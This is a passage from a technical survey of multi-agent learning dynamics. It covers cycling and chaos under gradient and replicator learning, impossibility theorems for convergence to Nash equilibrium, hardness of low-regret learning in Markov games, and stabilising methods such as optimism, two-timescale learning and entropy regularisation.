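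### Gradient steps that spiral outwards

Suppose both players move at the same time, and each shifts its number a little in the direction that improves its own result. With steps of size h, the updates are:

x ← x − h · y

y ← y + h · x

The new squared distance from the equilibrium is (x − hy)² + (y + hx)². The xy terms cancel, leaving (1 + h²)(x² + y²), so each step multiplies the distance by √(1 + h²). At h = 0.1, the players circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps, and after 100 steps they are 1.64 times as far from it as when they started.

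Smaller steps make the spiral widen more slowly. With h = 0.01, the players need 1,000 steps to travel as far around, but their distance from the origin grows by a factor of only 1.05. In continuous time, where the steps become infinitely small, x changes at rate −y and y at rate x. The rate of change of x² + y² is then −2xy + 2xy = 0, so the path is a circle.

Shrinking the steps during training doesn't produce convergence either. With a step size of 1/n at step n, which satisfies the conditions in the single-agent convergence proof, the players' distance from the equilibrium grows by only a finite amount, but the steps still add up to infinity. The players therefore keep circling, more and more slowly, at almost twice their starting distance. If they instead take turns with a fixed step size h, so that the second player responds to the new x, the quantity x² + y² − hxy stays constant. This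 stops them from spiralling outwards, but they still don't converge to the equilibrium.

### Reinforcement learning in slow motion

Sato and Crutchfield (2002), in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, derived a similar continuous-time description for agents that learn from rewards. Each agent keeps a score Q_i for each action i and chooses that action with probability x_i proportional to exp(λ · Q_i), the same exponential rule as in a quantal response equilibrium. The agents play many rounds between policy changes, so random variation in rewards averages out and each score rises at rate R_i, the action's average payoff against the opponent's current policy.

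The rule for choosing actions implies that log x_i − log x_j = λ(Q_i − Q_j), so this difference changes at rate λ(R_i − R_j). Now average both sides over all actions j, weighting each by x_j. The log x_j terms contribute nothing, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and their changes therefore add up to 0. The result is the replicator equation:

dx_i/dt = λ · x_i · (R_i − R̄)

Here R̄ is the agent's average payoff over all its actions. Actions that earn more than this average become more likely, and those that earn less become less likely. Biologists use the same equation for a population in which successful strategies spread.

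In matching pennies the equations become:

dp/dt = 2λ · p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

dq/dt = −2λ · q(1 − q)(2p − 1)

The product p(1 − p) · q(1 − q) stays constant along a path, because any rise in one player's factor exactly offsets a fall in the other's. At the equilibrium the product is 0.0625, its largest possible value. Players who start at p = 0.7 and q = 0.5 have a product of 0.0525, so they never reach the equilibrium, and both probabilities swing between 0.3 and 0.7 forever.

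Average play does converge. The logarithm of p / (1 − p) changes at a rate proportional to 2q − 1 and returns to its starting value after each circuit. The average of 2q − 1 over a circuit is therefore 0, so the average of q is one half.

Other zero-sum games have a similar conserved quantity, provided that the equilibrium is interior, meaning that it gives every action a positive probability. Let x* and y* be the players' equilibrium policies. The quantity is a measure of distance from the equilibrium, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

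D = Σ x*_i · log(x*_i / x_i) + Σ y*_j · log(y*_j / y_j)

By the replicator equation, D changes at rate −λ[V(x*, y) − V(x, y*)], where V is the row player's average payoff. At an interior equilibrium, each player's equilibrium policy gives the same average payoff whatever the other player does. Both terms therefore equal the value of the game, so D stays constant.

### Recurrence, and the drift to the boundary

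Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, extended this result to continuous-time follow-the-regularised-leader, a family of algorithms that includes multiplicative weights. They proved that in zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, the learners' policies are Poincaré recurrent, meaning that from almost every starting point, the policies return arbitrarily close to where they began infinitely often.

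The proof tracks the gaps between each player's accumulated payoffs for different actions. How fast one player's gaps change depends only on the other player's policy. A set of starting points can therefore stretch or bend as learning proceeds, but its volume stays the same, so it cannot shrink to a single point. A conserved quantity like D keeps the paths within a bounded region. A small ball of starting points must therefore come back to overlap one of its earlier positions, because otherwise it would need unlimited room.

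Each player can use a different regulariser, and the result also covers networks in which every connected pair plays a zero-sum game. If the equilibrium leaves some actions unused, the learners gradually abandon those actions and keep moving among the rest. They can settle only if the game has a single, deterministic equilibrium.

Meanwhile, each player's average regret shrinks quickly. With two actions and λ = 1, the theorem bounds it by log 2 / t after t units of time, which is about 0.007 at t = 100.

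The finite step sizes of real algorithms turn the closed orbits into outward spirals. Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, multiplicative weights with step size h behaves almost exactly like the x · y update, so at h = 0.1 a small departure doubles about every 140 steps. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that the distance D does not shrink from one step to the next in any zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium. Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, showed that at any constant step size the policies approach the boundary, where some action's probability is close to zero. In matching pennies, play becomes almost deterministic. The optimistic methods described earlier avoid this drift.

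### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

The state of play in matching pennies consists of two numbers, and a smooth path confined to a plane cannot be chaotic. Rock-paper-scissors has four numbers, because each player has two free probabilities. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) showed in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* that learning in this game can be chaotic.

"Chaos in learning a simple two-person game" modifies rock-paper-scissors so that a tie gives ε to one player and −ε to the other. Its example is two broadcasters competing for the same time slot, whose audience prefers sport to news, news to drama and drama to sport. If both show the same kind of programme, the audience may still favour one company. The game remains zero-sum, and its only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time.

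Sato and colleagues simulated the replicator equations from starting points that differed only in how the first player divided half its probability between paper and scissors. When ε was 0, every path was regular, like a combination of two cycles with different periods. When ε was 0.25 or 0.5, some paths were regular and others chaotic, and the two types lay so close together that no one could tell from a starting point which type would follow.

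The researchers identified the chaotic paths by calculating Lyapunov exponents, which measure how fast nearby paths separate. If two paths start a tiny distance d apart and the largest exponent is L, their separation after time t is roughly d · e^(Lt) while it remains small. A positive exponent indicates chaos, and an exponent of zero means the separation grows slowly or not at all. The table gives the largest exponent for five starting points.

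| Tie payoff ε | Paper 1% | Paper 2% | Paper 3% | Paper 4% | Paper 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.25 | 0.049 | 0.035 | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.062 | 0.035 | 0.028 | 0.012 | 0.000 |

The exact exponents in the first row are all zero, so the small values there indicate the size of the numerical error. At an exponent of 0.049, the separation between nearby trajectories grows tenfold about every 47 time units. An observer who knows the starting policies to within one part in a million can therefore forecast play for only about 280 units, and measuring them ten times more precisely would add about 47 more.

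Every path, chaotic or regular, has the same average payoff as the equilibrium, ε / 3 for the first player. The payoff varies more from moment to moment than it would at equilibrium, so a risk-averse player would prefer the equilibrium.

If the two tie payoffs do not sum to zero, the game is no longer zero-sum. When they were −0.1 and 0.05, the players approached a cycle of nearly deterministic play, from rock to paper to scissors, and spent steadily longer on each move. With payoffs of 0.1 and −0.05, the time they spent on each move also grew on average, but irregularly.

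Sato and colleagues argue that chaos can sustain itself because simple forecasting cannot exploit it. If an opponent's learning followed a regular cycle, even a crude forecaster could predict its next policy and profit, so regular cycles should not survive among clever players. They conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will either reach equilibrium or become chaotic. Their learners do not forecast, so the simulations don't test this conjecture.

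### Cycles in general-sum games

In zero-sum games, the average policies of cycling learners approach an equilibrium. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that this can fail in general-sum games. In Shapley's game, the row player wants to match the column player, and the column player wants to be one step ahead.

| | Column: A | Column: B | Column: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row: A | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row: B | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
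| Row: C | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

Suppose both players use fictitious play, each best-responding to the other's past moves. From A–A, the column player eventually switches to B, then the row player switches to B, then the column player switches to C, and so on through the six cells in which one player wins. Each switch takes more evidence as the record of past moves grows. In the long run, the players stay in each cell about 1.47 times as long as in the one before, so each full circuit takes about ten times as long as the previous one. The latest circuit always makes up most of the record, so the frequencies of play never settle.

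The players earn more in this cycle than at equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random and earn 1/3 each. In the cycle, each round has a winner, and each player's average payoff swings between about 0.41 and 0.59.

Policy-gradient methods can fail in another way. Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, studied a class of games that includes the market game of Chu and colleagues. The state is a list of numbers that changes linearly with the players' actions, and each player tries to minimize a quadratic function of the state and its own effort. A single agent learning by policy gradient in such a problem provably finds the optimal policy, and versions of the method also converge in zero-sum games of this kind.

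With general-sum costs, the equilibrium can be a saddle point of the learning process, attracting the players in some directions and repelling them in others. Mazumdar and colleagues proved that players who start at random near such an equilibrium fail to converge to it with probability 1, because the starting points that lead there have zero volume, like a line in a plane. The players cannot settle anywhere else either, because every resting point of policy gradient in these games is a Nash equilibrium.

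The researchers then searched at random for such games, using two players, a two-number state and two parameters per player. They sampled 1,000 games for each setting of the costs, and depending on the setting, between 0 and 25 per cent had an equilibrium that repels policy gradient. In one example, the rates at which learning corrects deviations in four directions were 10.88, 2.02, −0.21 and −0.06. With a step size of 0.05, each update multiplies a deviation in the first direction by about 0.46, so it soon vanishes. In the third direction the factor is about 1.01, so the deviation doubles about every 66 updates.

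When Mazumdar and colleagues ran policy gradient on this game, the players moved away from the equilibrium and approached a limit cycle, a loop that attracts nearby paths. They reached the same loop from different starting points, whereas in the x · y game the circle depends on the starting distance from the equilibrium. The players' average policies did not approach the equilibrium, so deploying the average would not have helped. Smaller steps would not have helped because the saddle is a property of the game's gradients.

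Convergence depends on the learning rule as well as the game. Chu and colleagues study firms that compute best responses instead of taking small gradient steps. They show that when the equilibrium is stable enough under this rule, the error in the firms' policies shrinks at a rate of about t^(−1/4), the same as for a single learner with regret-optimal exploration. When the equilibrium is less stable, the policies converge more slowly.

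### Exploration and forgetting

A small pull towards random play can turn an outward spiral into an inward one. In the x · y game, if each player also shrinks its number by a fraction hη at every step, the distance from the equilibrium is multiplied by √((1 − hη)² + h²) per step. With h = η = 0.1, the distance falls to 0.61 times its starting value after 100 steps. Without the shrinkage, it grows to 1.64 times its starting value.

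Learners create this pull when they forget old experience or receive a bonus for random behaviour. Sato and Crutchfield let each score decay at rate φ. The logarithm of the ratio between two action probabilities then satisfies:

d/dt log(x_i / x_j) = λ(R_i − R_j) − φ · log(x_i / x_j)

The last term draws every pair of probabilities towards equality. Volume is no longer conserved, so paths can converge, though not necessarily to an equilibrium. With φ = 0.01 in rock-paper-scissors, Sato and Crutchfield found that the players could reach the equilibrium when the game was nearly zero-sum. In other cases they approached a limit cycle or a chaotic attractor, a region that draws paths in and where they then move unpredictably. For example, when the first player's tie payoff was 0.5, a tie payoff of 0.025 for the second player produced a cycle, and −0.365 produced chaos.

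*Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to Markov games. The agents use an actor–critic method, in which a critic estimates Q-values and an actor, which learns much more slowly, adjusts the policy. Without exploration, the learning process conserves a weighted form of volume, so no interior equilibrium can attract all nearby policies.

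The test game is matching pennies with two states. The players swap roles between states, and the state changes whenever the first player shows heads. With a discount factor of γ = 0, the policies in each state trace their own closed loops. At γ = 0.5, the loops influence each other and the paths become more intricate. At γ = 0.95, learning is chaotic, and changing the initial probabilities by 0.001 eventually leads to quite different behaviour. Weighting future rewards makes learning less stable here because each player's Q-values in one state depend on both players' policies in the other.

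Geng and colleagues then added an entropy bonus, a reward for random policies, with weight η. An interior equilibrium is stable exactly when η exceeds the fastest rate at which the value estimates amplify a small deviation. With η = 0.1, the largest Lyapunov exponent was negative at every discount factor they tested. At γ = 0.95, learning converged from all ten random starting points to the equilibrium, in which both players choose each action with probability 1/2. The bonus makes an action's past advantage fade over a time of about 1/η.

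Exploration also changes where the learners end up. Geng and colleagues studied a prisoner's dilemma in which any defection ruins the environment, which then gives no reward until it recovers, with a 5 per cent chance of recovery at each step. With γ = 0.9 and an exploration bonus of 0.5, only about half of the starting policies led to cooperation, but all of them did when the bonus was 1.5. Larger bonuses made the agents too random to sustain full cooperation.

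Competitive games have a similar trade-off. Let T = 1/λ, so a higher T means more exploration. *Beyond Strict Competition* (Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras, 2023) shows that when the learners settle, no player can gain more than T · log n by deviating, where n is the number of actions. With three actions, that is about 0.11 at T = 0.1 and 0.22 at T = 0.2. The paper also covers almost zero-sum games, where the gain from any change of policy differs by at most δ from the corresponding gain in a zero-sum game. With N players, the learners end up within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of Nδ / T of the zero-sum game's quantal response equilibrium. For two players and δ = 0.01, doubling T from 0.1 to 0.2 halves this limit from 0.2 to 0.1. The limit holds even if the learners never settle, so any cycles or chaos must stay within it.

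### More agents and denser connections

One game with cycles reveals little about how common they are, so in 2013 Tobias Galla and J. Doyne Farmer drew the payoffs of two-player games at random and varied how strongly the players' interests conflicted. Hussain and Belardinelli (2024), in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks*, describe the result as a boundary between stable and unstable learning that depends on the degree of conflict and the amount of exploration. Any positive amount of exploration is enough for stability when the game is exactly zero-sum, and learners need more exploration as the conflict weakens. In 2018, Galla, Farmer and James Sanders found that the stable region seemed to vanish as the number of players increased, if every player interacted with all the others.

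Hussain and Belardinelli showed that whether learning converges depends on the number of neighbours each agent has. In their theory, which is exact only for a very large number of actions, the total number of agents does not affect the boundary between convergence and non-convergence. They tested this on random games with 50 actions per agent and 75,000 steps of learning. Adding agents to a ring, where each has two neighbours, did not make learning less stable. In fully connected networks, where each new agent adds a neighbour for everyone, learners needed more exploration to settle as agents were added. With 50 agents playing a version of rock-paper-scissors on a ring, an exploration rate of T ≈ 0.3 was enough for them to settle. The tests may overstate instability, because a learner that converges slowly can look as if it isn't converging.

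Large numbers can also destabilise learners whose interests do not conflict directly, because they all react at once. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues (2023), in *Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates*, studied drivers who choose between two roads that slow down as traffic increases. If a share x of the drivers takes the first road and all of them use multiplicative weights, the next share is:

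x′ = x / (x + (1 − x) · exp(a(x − b)))

Here b is the equilibrium share of drivers on the first road, and a grows with both the learning rate and the number of drivers. Suppose b = 0.4 and half the drivers are on the first road. With a = 4, the next share is 0.401, almost exactly the equilibrium. With a = 12, it is 0.23, which overshoots the equilibrium and ends up further from it than before. For b = 0.4, the equilibrium becomes unstable once a exceeds about 8.3. Earlier work had shown that chaos typically follows when the population is large enough.

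One possible remedy is to let the drivers adjust their learning rates, taking smaller steps when one road has clearly been better and larger steps when the two have seemed equal. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues proved that chaos persists at high enough learning rates. There are uncountably many starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate.

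Most of these results describe idealised learners that know the average payoff of every action. In *Learning Dynamics of the Influencer's Game in Resource Landscapes*, Lovett and Fu (2026) tested whether independent Q-learners behave the same way. Their players choose positions on a line and compete for resources spread along it, as job seekers might choose which skills to develop. Each player's influence fades with distance over a range σ, called its reach. The theory predicts that all N players gather at the centre if σ exceeds √((N − 2) / (N − 1)) times the standard deviation of the resources. This threshold is zero for two players, so they always gather there, and it rises with each extra player.

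With three players and resources concentrated around two peaks, the gradient learners left the centre when the reach fell below 0.189 and spread out to fixed positions. Below about 0.158, they chased one another round the landscape. At a reach of 0.125, 97 per cent of 10,000 random starts led to cycles. At still shorter reaches, two players settled near one peak and the third near the other.

The Q-learners saw only their own positions and rewards, moved on a discrete grid and chose actions partly at random. They left the centre at a reach of about 0.169, slightly below the predicted threshold, probably because the grid hid small gains from moving. At a reach of 0.15, they oscillated collectively and persistently under the same conditions in which the gradient learners cycled.

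## When independent learners can and cannot be guaranteed to converge

A learner that cycles under one update rule might converge under a better one, and several such rules exist for two-player zero-sum games. For games in general, theorists have proved that no rule of certain broad kinds always reaches a Nash equilibrium. The rules these proofs don't cover need extra information, randomness or a great deal of time.

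### Rules that ignore the other players' payoffs

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) calls a learning rule uncoupled if a player's adjustments can depend on its own payoffs and everyone's current policies, but not on the other players' payoffs. Gradient steps, fictitious play and the replicator equation are all uncoupled. Independent learners have even less information, since they don't see the others' policies.

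The theorem covers continuous-time rules that adjust each player's policy smoothly, using only the current policies and that player's own payoffs. No such rule reaches the equilibrium in every game, even among games that each have a single equilibrium and differ only slightly in their payoffs.

One of the two proofs uses a three-player game that James Jordan introduced in 1993. Each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 earns 1 by mismatching player 2, player 2 by mismatching player 3, and player 3 by mismatching player 1. In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability 0.5. If player 3 instead earns 1.083 for showing heads against player 1's tails, player 3 is indifferent between heads and tails only when player 1 shows heads with probability 1.083 / 2.083 = 0.52. Player 1's equilibrium policy therefore depends on player 3's payoffs, which player 1 cannot see.

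In the altered game, the equilibrium has player 1 at 0.52 and the others at 0.5, so a rule that converges there must leave player 1 where it is. In the original game, player 1 has the same payoffs and faces the same policies, so an uncoupled rule also leaves it at 0.52, although the equilibrium is at 0.5. The same argument applies to players 2 and 3, so near the equilibrium no player corrects its own deviation. A rule that attracts policies from every direction must shrink any small region around the equilibrium, at a rate equal to the sum of the players' rates of self-correction. That sum is zero here, so the equilibrium repels the players in at least one direction.

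Earlier impossibility results, starting with Shapley's in 1964, assumed that players move towards higher payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell's proof does not need that assumption, which suggests that the obstacle is missing information. This also explains why uncoupled rules do converge in zero-sum and two-player potential games, where a player can work out what it needs to know about the other's payoffs from its own. Uncoupled rules can also reach correlated equilibria in any game. Hart and Mas-Colell half-seriously propose a "Coordination Conservation Law", under which coordination must enter through either the equilibrium concept or the learning rule.

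### Rules that know the whole game

*An Impossibility Theorem in Game Dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) drops the restriction on information. Its learning rules may use every player's payoffs and may differ from game to game. They need only be continuous, deterministic and memoryless, so that the current policies alone determine the next ones. Even so, in some games no such rule converges to the Nash equilibria in the sense that the theorem requires. The proof uses a game from Kohlberg and Mertens (1986).

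| | Column: A | Column: B | Column: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row: A | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row: B | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Row: C | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six cells are equilibria: A–A, A–C, B–C, B–B, C–B and C–A. Between each cell and the next, one player can shift gradually from one action to another, and every mixture along the way is also an equilibrium. The equilibria therefore form a closed, six-sided loop. The set of all policy pairs has no hole, so no continuous process can move all of it onto the loop, just as nobody can press a rubber disc onto its own rim without tearing it.

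The paper's abstract describes this as a failure to converge from all starting points, but that description depends on a strict definition of convergence. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that a simple rule reaches an equilibrium from every starting point in every game by choosing one equilibrium, say A–A, and moving straight towards it. The theorem excludes this rule because arbitrarily small disturbances can turn it into a cycle. With such disturbances, players resting on the loop could drift along it to the far side, slip off, travel back across the middle to A–A and start drifting again.

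In almost all games the equilibria are isolated, so there is no loop of them to drift along. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), an earlier version of the impossibility paper, shows that the straight-line rule meets even the strict definition in these games. But the impossibility still holds for approximate equilibria, where no player can gain more than ε by switching strategy. In the game above, these form a thickened ring, which keeps its hole for ε up to about 0.09 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Small changes to any of the 18 payoffs don't close the hole, so randomly drawn payoffs have a nonzero probability of producing such a game.

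To follow the straight-line rule, the players must already know the equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues show that even a single step is hard to compute. The step's direction defines a line that contains the equilibrium, and they give an efficient method for finding an equilibrium on a given line. An efficient way to compute the step would therefore give an efficient way to compute Nash equilibria, which most computer scientists believe does not exist. They write this assumption as PPAD ≠ P. PPAD is a class of problems whose hardest members include computing a Nash equilibrium, and P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some power of the problem's size.

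Biggar and colleagues conjecture that the same holds for every rule that converges in all games. They prove a version for rules that come with an easily computed measure of progress, under a related assumption. The general conjecture looks harder, because a rule could take such small steps that observing it for any reasonable time reveals nothing about where it will converge.

### Random search and memory

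Both theorems assume deterministic rules without memory. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, show that if a game has an equilibrium in deterministic policies, players who experiment randomly and remember the last two rounds can find one with probability 1. Each player repeats its action if everyone played the same actions in both rounds and its own was a best response. Otherwise it picks an action at random.

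That rule requires players to observe one another. *Regret testing* (Foster and Young, 2006) proposes a method for two-player games that removes this requirement. A player keeps one policy for a long block of rounds, occasionally tries other actions, and draws a new policy at random if one of those actions did noticeably better. Play comes arbitrarily close to equilibrium behaviour. Germano and Lugosi modified the method so that the policies converge with probability 1 in any finite game, even though each player sees only its own past payoffs and need not know that it has opponents.

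These methods amount to searching until no player has a reason to switch actions, which can take an extremely long time. With two players and ten actions each, the chance that two consecutive rounds of random play both produce a given joint action is 1 in 10,000. With ten players and five actions each, it is about 1 in 95 trillion.

### Low regret in games with several states

In one-shot games, independent learners can aim for a coarse correlated equilibrium instead of a Nash equilibrium, and can reach it efficiently with no-regret rules such as multiplicative weights. In Markov games, no learner can keep its regret low against arbitrary opponents, but in self-play each agent only has to do well against others that run the same algorithm.

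Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, proved that if PPAD ≠ P, no polynomial-time algorithm gives both players low regret in every two-player general-sum Markov game when their policies depend only on the current state. They proved a similar result for three players whose policies can use the whole history, under a slightly stronger assumption. Both results hold even if a central program knows the game and computes all the policies, provided that the agents randomise independently. They also proved, without any unproved assumption, that if the game is unknown, the number of episodes required for low regret grows exponentially with the number of players.

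Yorulmaz and colleagues attribute the obstacle to how regret adds up. In a one-shot game, every round counts equally. In a Markov game, the regret at a given state is weighted by how often the alternative policy would have reached that state, which depends on the other agents' changing policies. Suppose that over 100 episodes, a different action in some room would have gained 1 in each even episode and lost 1 in each odd one. If every episode counts equally, the total is 0. But if the other agents would have let the alternative policy into the room only in even episodes, the regret is 50. The learner doesn't know these weights.

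Foster and colleagues' proof shows that a low-regret algorithm could be used to find an approximate Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game for which this is known to be hard. The proof builds a Markov game in which the players play the one-shot game many times per episode. Suppose an algorithm produces 1,000 joint policies with low regret. A player who deviates can watch the opponent's early moves to work out which of the 1,000 policies is in use, then best-respond for the rest of the episode. Identifying the policy takes only about ten yes-or-no clues. Because regret is low, such deviations gain almost nothing, so the players must already be best-responding to each other in some rounds. Since they randomise independently, their play in those rounds is close to a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game.

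V-learning, a family of algorithms from 2021, avoids this barrier by letting agents share randomness. Each agent stores a value for each state and updates a policy over its own actions with a no-regret rule, so it doesn't need Q-values for joint actions. After training, the agents draw the same random episode from their training history and play the policies they held then. Because these policies come from the same episode, the agents' actions stay correlated, and the resulting distribution is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. Foster and colleagues note that the policies V-learning plays during training cannot themselves guarantee low regret if PPAD ≠ P.

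Yorulmaz and colleagues extend the hardness result to discounted games. They show that, for any fixed discount factor, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a highly accurate coarse correlated equilibrium made up of a manageable number of independent joint policies, assuming a basic problem in PPAD takes exponential time.

They also give an algorithm that does work, slowly. Each agent runs an optimistic no-regret rule in every state, with a learning rate that increases from the first step of the episode to the last. Early choices then change slowly, so the chances of reaching later states change slowly too. In a game of H steps, the learning rate at step h is proportional to:

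T^(−(3(H − h) + 1) / (3H + 1))

Here T is the number of episodes. With two steps and 10,000 episodes, the rates are about 0.005 at the first step and 0.27 at the second. The most any agent could have gained per episode by deviating shrinks as T^(−3/(3H + 1)). Ignoring constants, reducing this gain to 0.1 takes about 22 episodes in a one-step game, 215 in a two-step game and 22 billion in a ten-step game, since each extra step multiplies the number by ten.

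In a discounted game, the agents can ignore rewards beyond some point, so the bound on episodes grows more slowly than exponentially as the required accuracy increases. For an error of 0.1 at γ = 0.5, the agents need to consider only six steps, and the bound is about 170 million episodes, again ignoring constants. At γ = 0.9, they need 51 steps and the bound is more than 10^66 episodes. These are worst-case figures. In four small test games, the possible gain from deviating fell steadily over 1,000 episodes when the agents received exact Q-values for their own actions, and over 500,000 episodes when they saw only their own play.

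### Zero-sum games and two learning speeds

Convergence is easier to guarantee in two-player zero-sum games. With a single state, the average policies of no-regret learners approach an equilibrium. With several states, this can fail if the action probabilities are averaged separately in each state. Suppose an agent earns 1 only by turning right at two junctions in a row, and during training it alternated between turning right at both and turning left at both. Picking one of these policies at random each episode earns 0.5 on average. Averaging them at each junction earns 0.25, because the agent then turns right with probability one half each time.

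In *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021) gave one player a much higher learning rate than the other. The faster player stays close to a best response to the slower one, so the slower player in effect minimises its worst-case loss.

The x · y game shows the effect when x and y must stay between −1 and 1, as they do in matching pennies. Suppose x learns 100 times more slowly than y. When x is positive, y rises to 1 and stays there while x slowly falls. Once x drops below 0, y starts to fall, and by the time y reaches 0, x is at about −0.1. The pattern then reverses. In the long run x swings between about −0.1 and 0.1, and y between −1 and 1. An opponent can therefore gain at most about 0.1 against x, but as much as 1 against y when y is at −1 or 1.

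The theorem guarantees that a policy drawn at random from the slow player's training history has an expected error of at most ε, but it gives no such guarantee for the fast player. To obtain both policies, the designer can train twice with the roles swapped. The slow and fast learning rates are proportional to ε^10.5 and ε^6, so at ε = 0.1 the slow player's rate is about 30,000 times smaller, ignoring constants. Both players must keep exploring, and the number of episodes needed grows polynomially with 1/ε, the size of the game and the difficulty of reaching its rarest states. The players don't observe each other's actions, but they must agree beforehand on who is slow.

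Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, removed the need for that agreement by having each agent learn at both speeds. Each agent quickly updates Q-values for its own actions and more slowly updates a value for each state. While the state values barely change, the players are in effect repeating a fixed zero-sum stage game, in which softened best responses converge. The slow updates then resemble minimax-Q's repeated solving of stage games, but the agents don't need to observe the opponent's actions.

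Ordinary Q-learning corrects an action's value only when the agent takes that action, so estimates for rare actions lag behind. Sayin and colleagues divide the step size by the action's probability, so an action played 5 per cent of the time gets a step 20 times larger. When both players use this rule, their policies converge to a Nash equilibrium. If the opponent instead settles on a fixed policy, the learner converges to a best response. The algorithm therefore meets Bowling and Veloso's criteria of rationality and convergence, though the theorem gives no rate of convergence.

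*Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2023) removes the assumptions about transitions that earlier proofs made, again with each player seeing only the state and its own reward. It also notes that an uncoupled algorithm that always converges must be rational, meaning that it learns a best response to an opponent with a fixed policy. The learner cannot distinguish such an opponent from one who has only one action, and in a game against a one-action opponent, the equilibrium strategy is a best response.

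The last policies converge slowly when learners have this little information. *The Harder Path* (2026) proves a T^(−1/4) lower bound for single-state games. The bound also applies to Markov games, since single-state games are a special case of them.

### Optimism, win-or-learn-fast and entropy

Both players can also keep the same speed and change the direction of their steps. Optimistic learners do this by responding to a forecast of the opponent's next move. In the x · y game the updates become:

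x ← x − h · (2y − previous y)

y ← y + h · (2x − previous x)

The players start at x = 1 and y = 0 with h = 0.1, and their previous values are the same. The first step gives x = 1 and y = 0.1, as it would without optimism. At the second step, the x player predicts that y will rise again, to 0.2, and moves to 0.98 instead of 0.99, while y rises to 0.2. Their distance from the equilibrium is now 1.0002, compared with 1.01 for ordinary gradient learners. After 100 steps it is about 0.61 for the optimistic learners and 1.64 for the ordinary ones. Ordinary learners respond to where the opponent has just been, and on a circular path this delay pushes them outwards. The optimistic learners' forecast more than makes up for the delay, so each step multiplies their distance by about √(1 − h²) instead of √(1 + h²).

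Optimism is less effective when payoffs are noisy because it doubles one measurement and subtracts another. If the measurements have independent noise with the same variance, the result has five times that variance. A related method, extragradient, takes a trial step, measures the gradient there and then moves from the original position. Daskalakis and colleagues found that it converged in small zero-sum Markov games, including some that don't meet the condition usually used to prove convergence. They left open whether it always converges.

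Under Bowling and Veloso's win-or-learn-fast rule, a player learns slowly when it is winning, meaning that its policy earns more against the current opponent than its equilibrium policy would, and quickly when it is losing. In the x · y game, the player choosing x is winning when x · y is negative, and the other when it is positive, so one player is always slow and the other fast. If the fast rate is twice the slow one, then with very small steps the distance from the equilibrium falls by a factor of √2 every quarter-turn, or 4 over a full circle. The convergence proof covers two players with two actions each. Since learners don't know their equilibrium policies, the practical version compares a player's current policy with the average of its past policies.

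Entropy regularisation, the reward for random play that stabilised learning in the previous section, makes the players converge to a point slightly away from the equilibrium. If the equilibrium of the x · y game is moved to x = 0.4 and y = 0, and each player is also pulled towards zero with strength 0.1, they settle at about x = 0.396 and y = −0.04. A pull of 0.01 reduces the error in y to 0.004, but the players take ten times as long to converge, and the step size must stay below about 0.02 or they spiral outwards again. Designers therefore often reduce the pull in stages, or move the point it pulls towards, as DeepMind did when training a program to play Stratego.

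### Potential games and weakly acyclic games

In a potential game, whenever one agent alone changes its policy, its payoff changes by exactly as much as a function Φ that is the same for every agent. In a common-payoff game, Φ is the shared reward. Games between selfish agents can also have a potential. Suppose two drivers choose between two roads, and a driver loses 1 when alone on a road and 2 when sharing it. Let Φ be −3 if they share a road and −2 if they split up. A driver who leaves a shared road gains 1, and Φ also rises by 1.

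When every agent follows its own gradient, the agents together perform gradient ascent on Φ, so they cannot cycle if their steps are small enough. With more agents, the steps may need to be smaller. Suppose each of N agents controls one number, the shared reward is minus the square of the sum, and the step size is 0.1. One agent alone multiplies the sum by 0.8 at every update. Ten agents multiply it by −1, so it flips sign forever, and eleven multiply it by −1.2, so its magnitude grows without limit. The two-road traffic example that became chaotic at high learning rates is also a potential game.

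Stefanos Leonardos and colleagues extended the idea to Markov games in 2021. They proved that independent policy gradient converges to a Nash equilibrium if, from every starting state, one potential function matches the change in any agent's total reward when only that agent changes its policy. With exact gradients, reaching an error of ε takes a number of updates proportional to 1/ε². Having a separate potential for the immediate rewards in each state is not enough. Suppose two agents move to one room if their actions match and to another if they differ. The first room always gives them rewards of 1 and −1, and the second gives −1 and 1. No action changes the immediate reward in any state, so each state has a constant potential, but the whole game is matching pennies.

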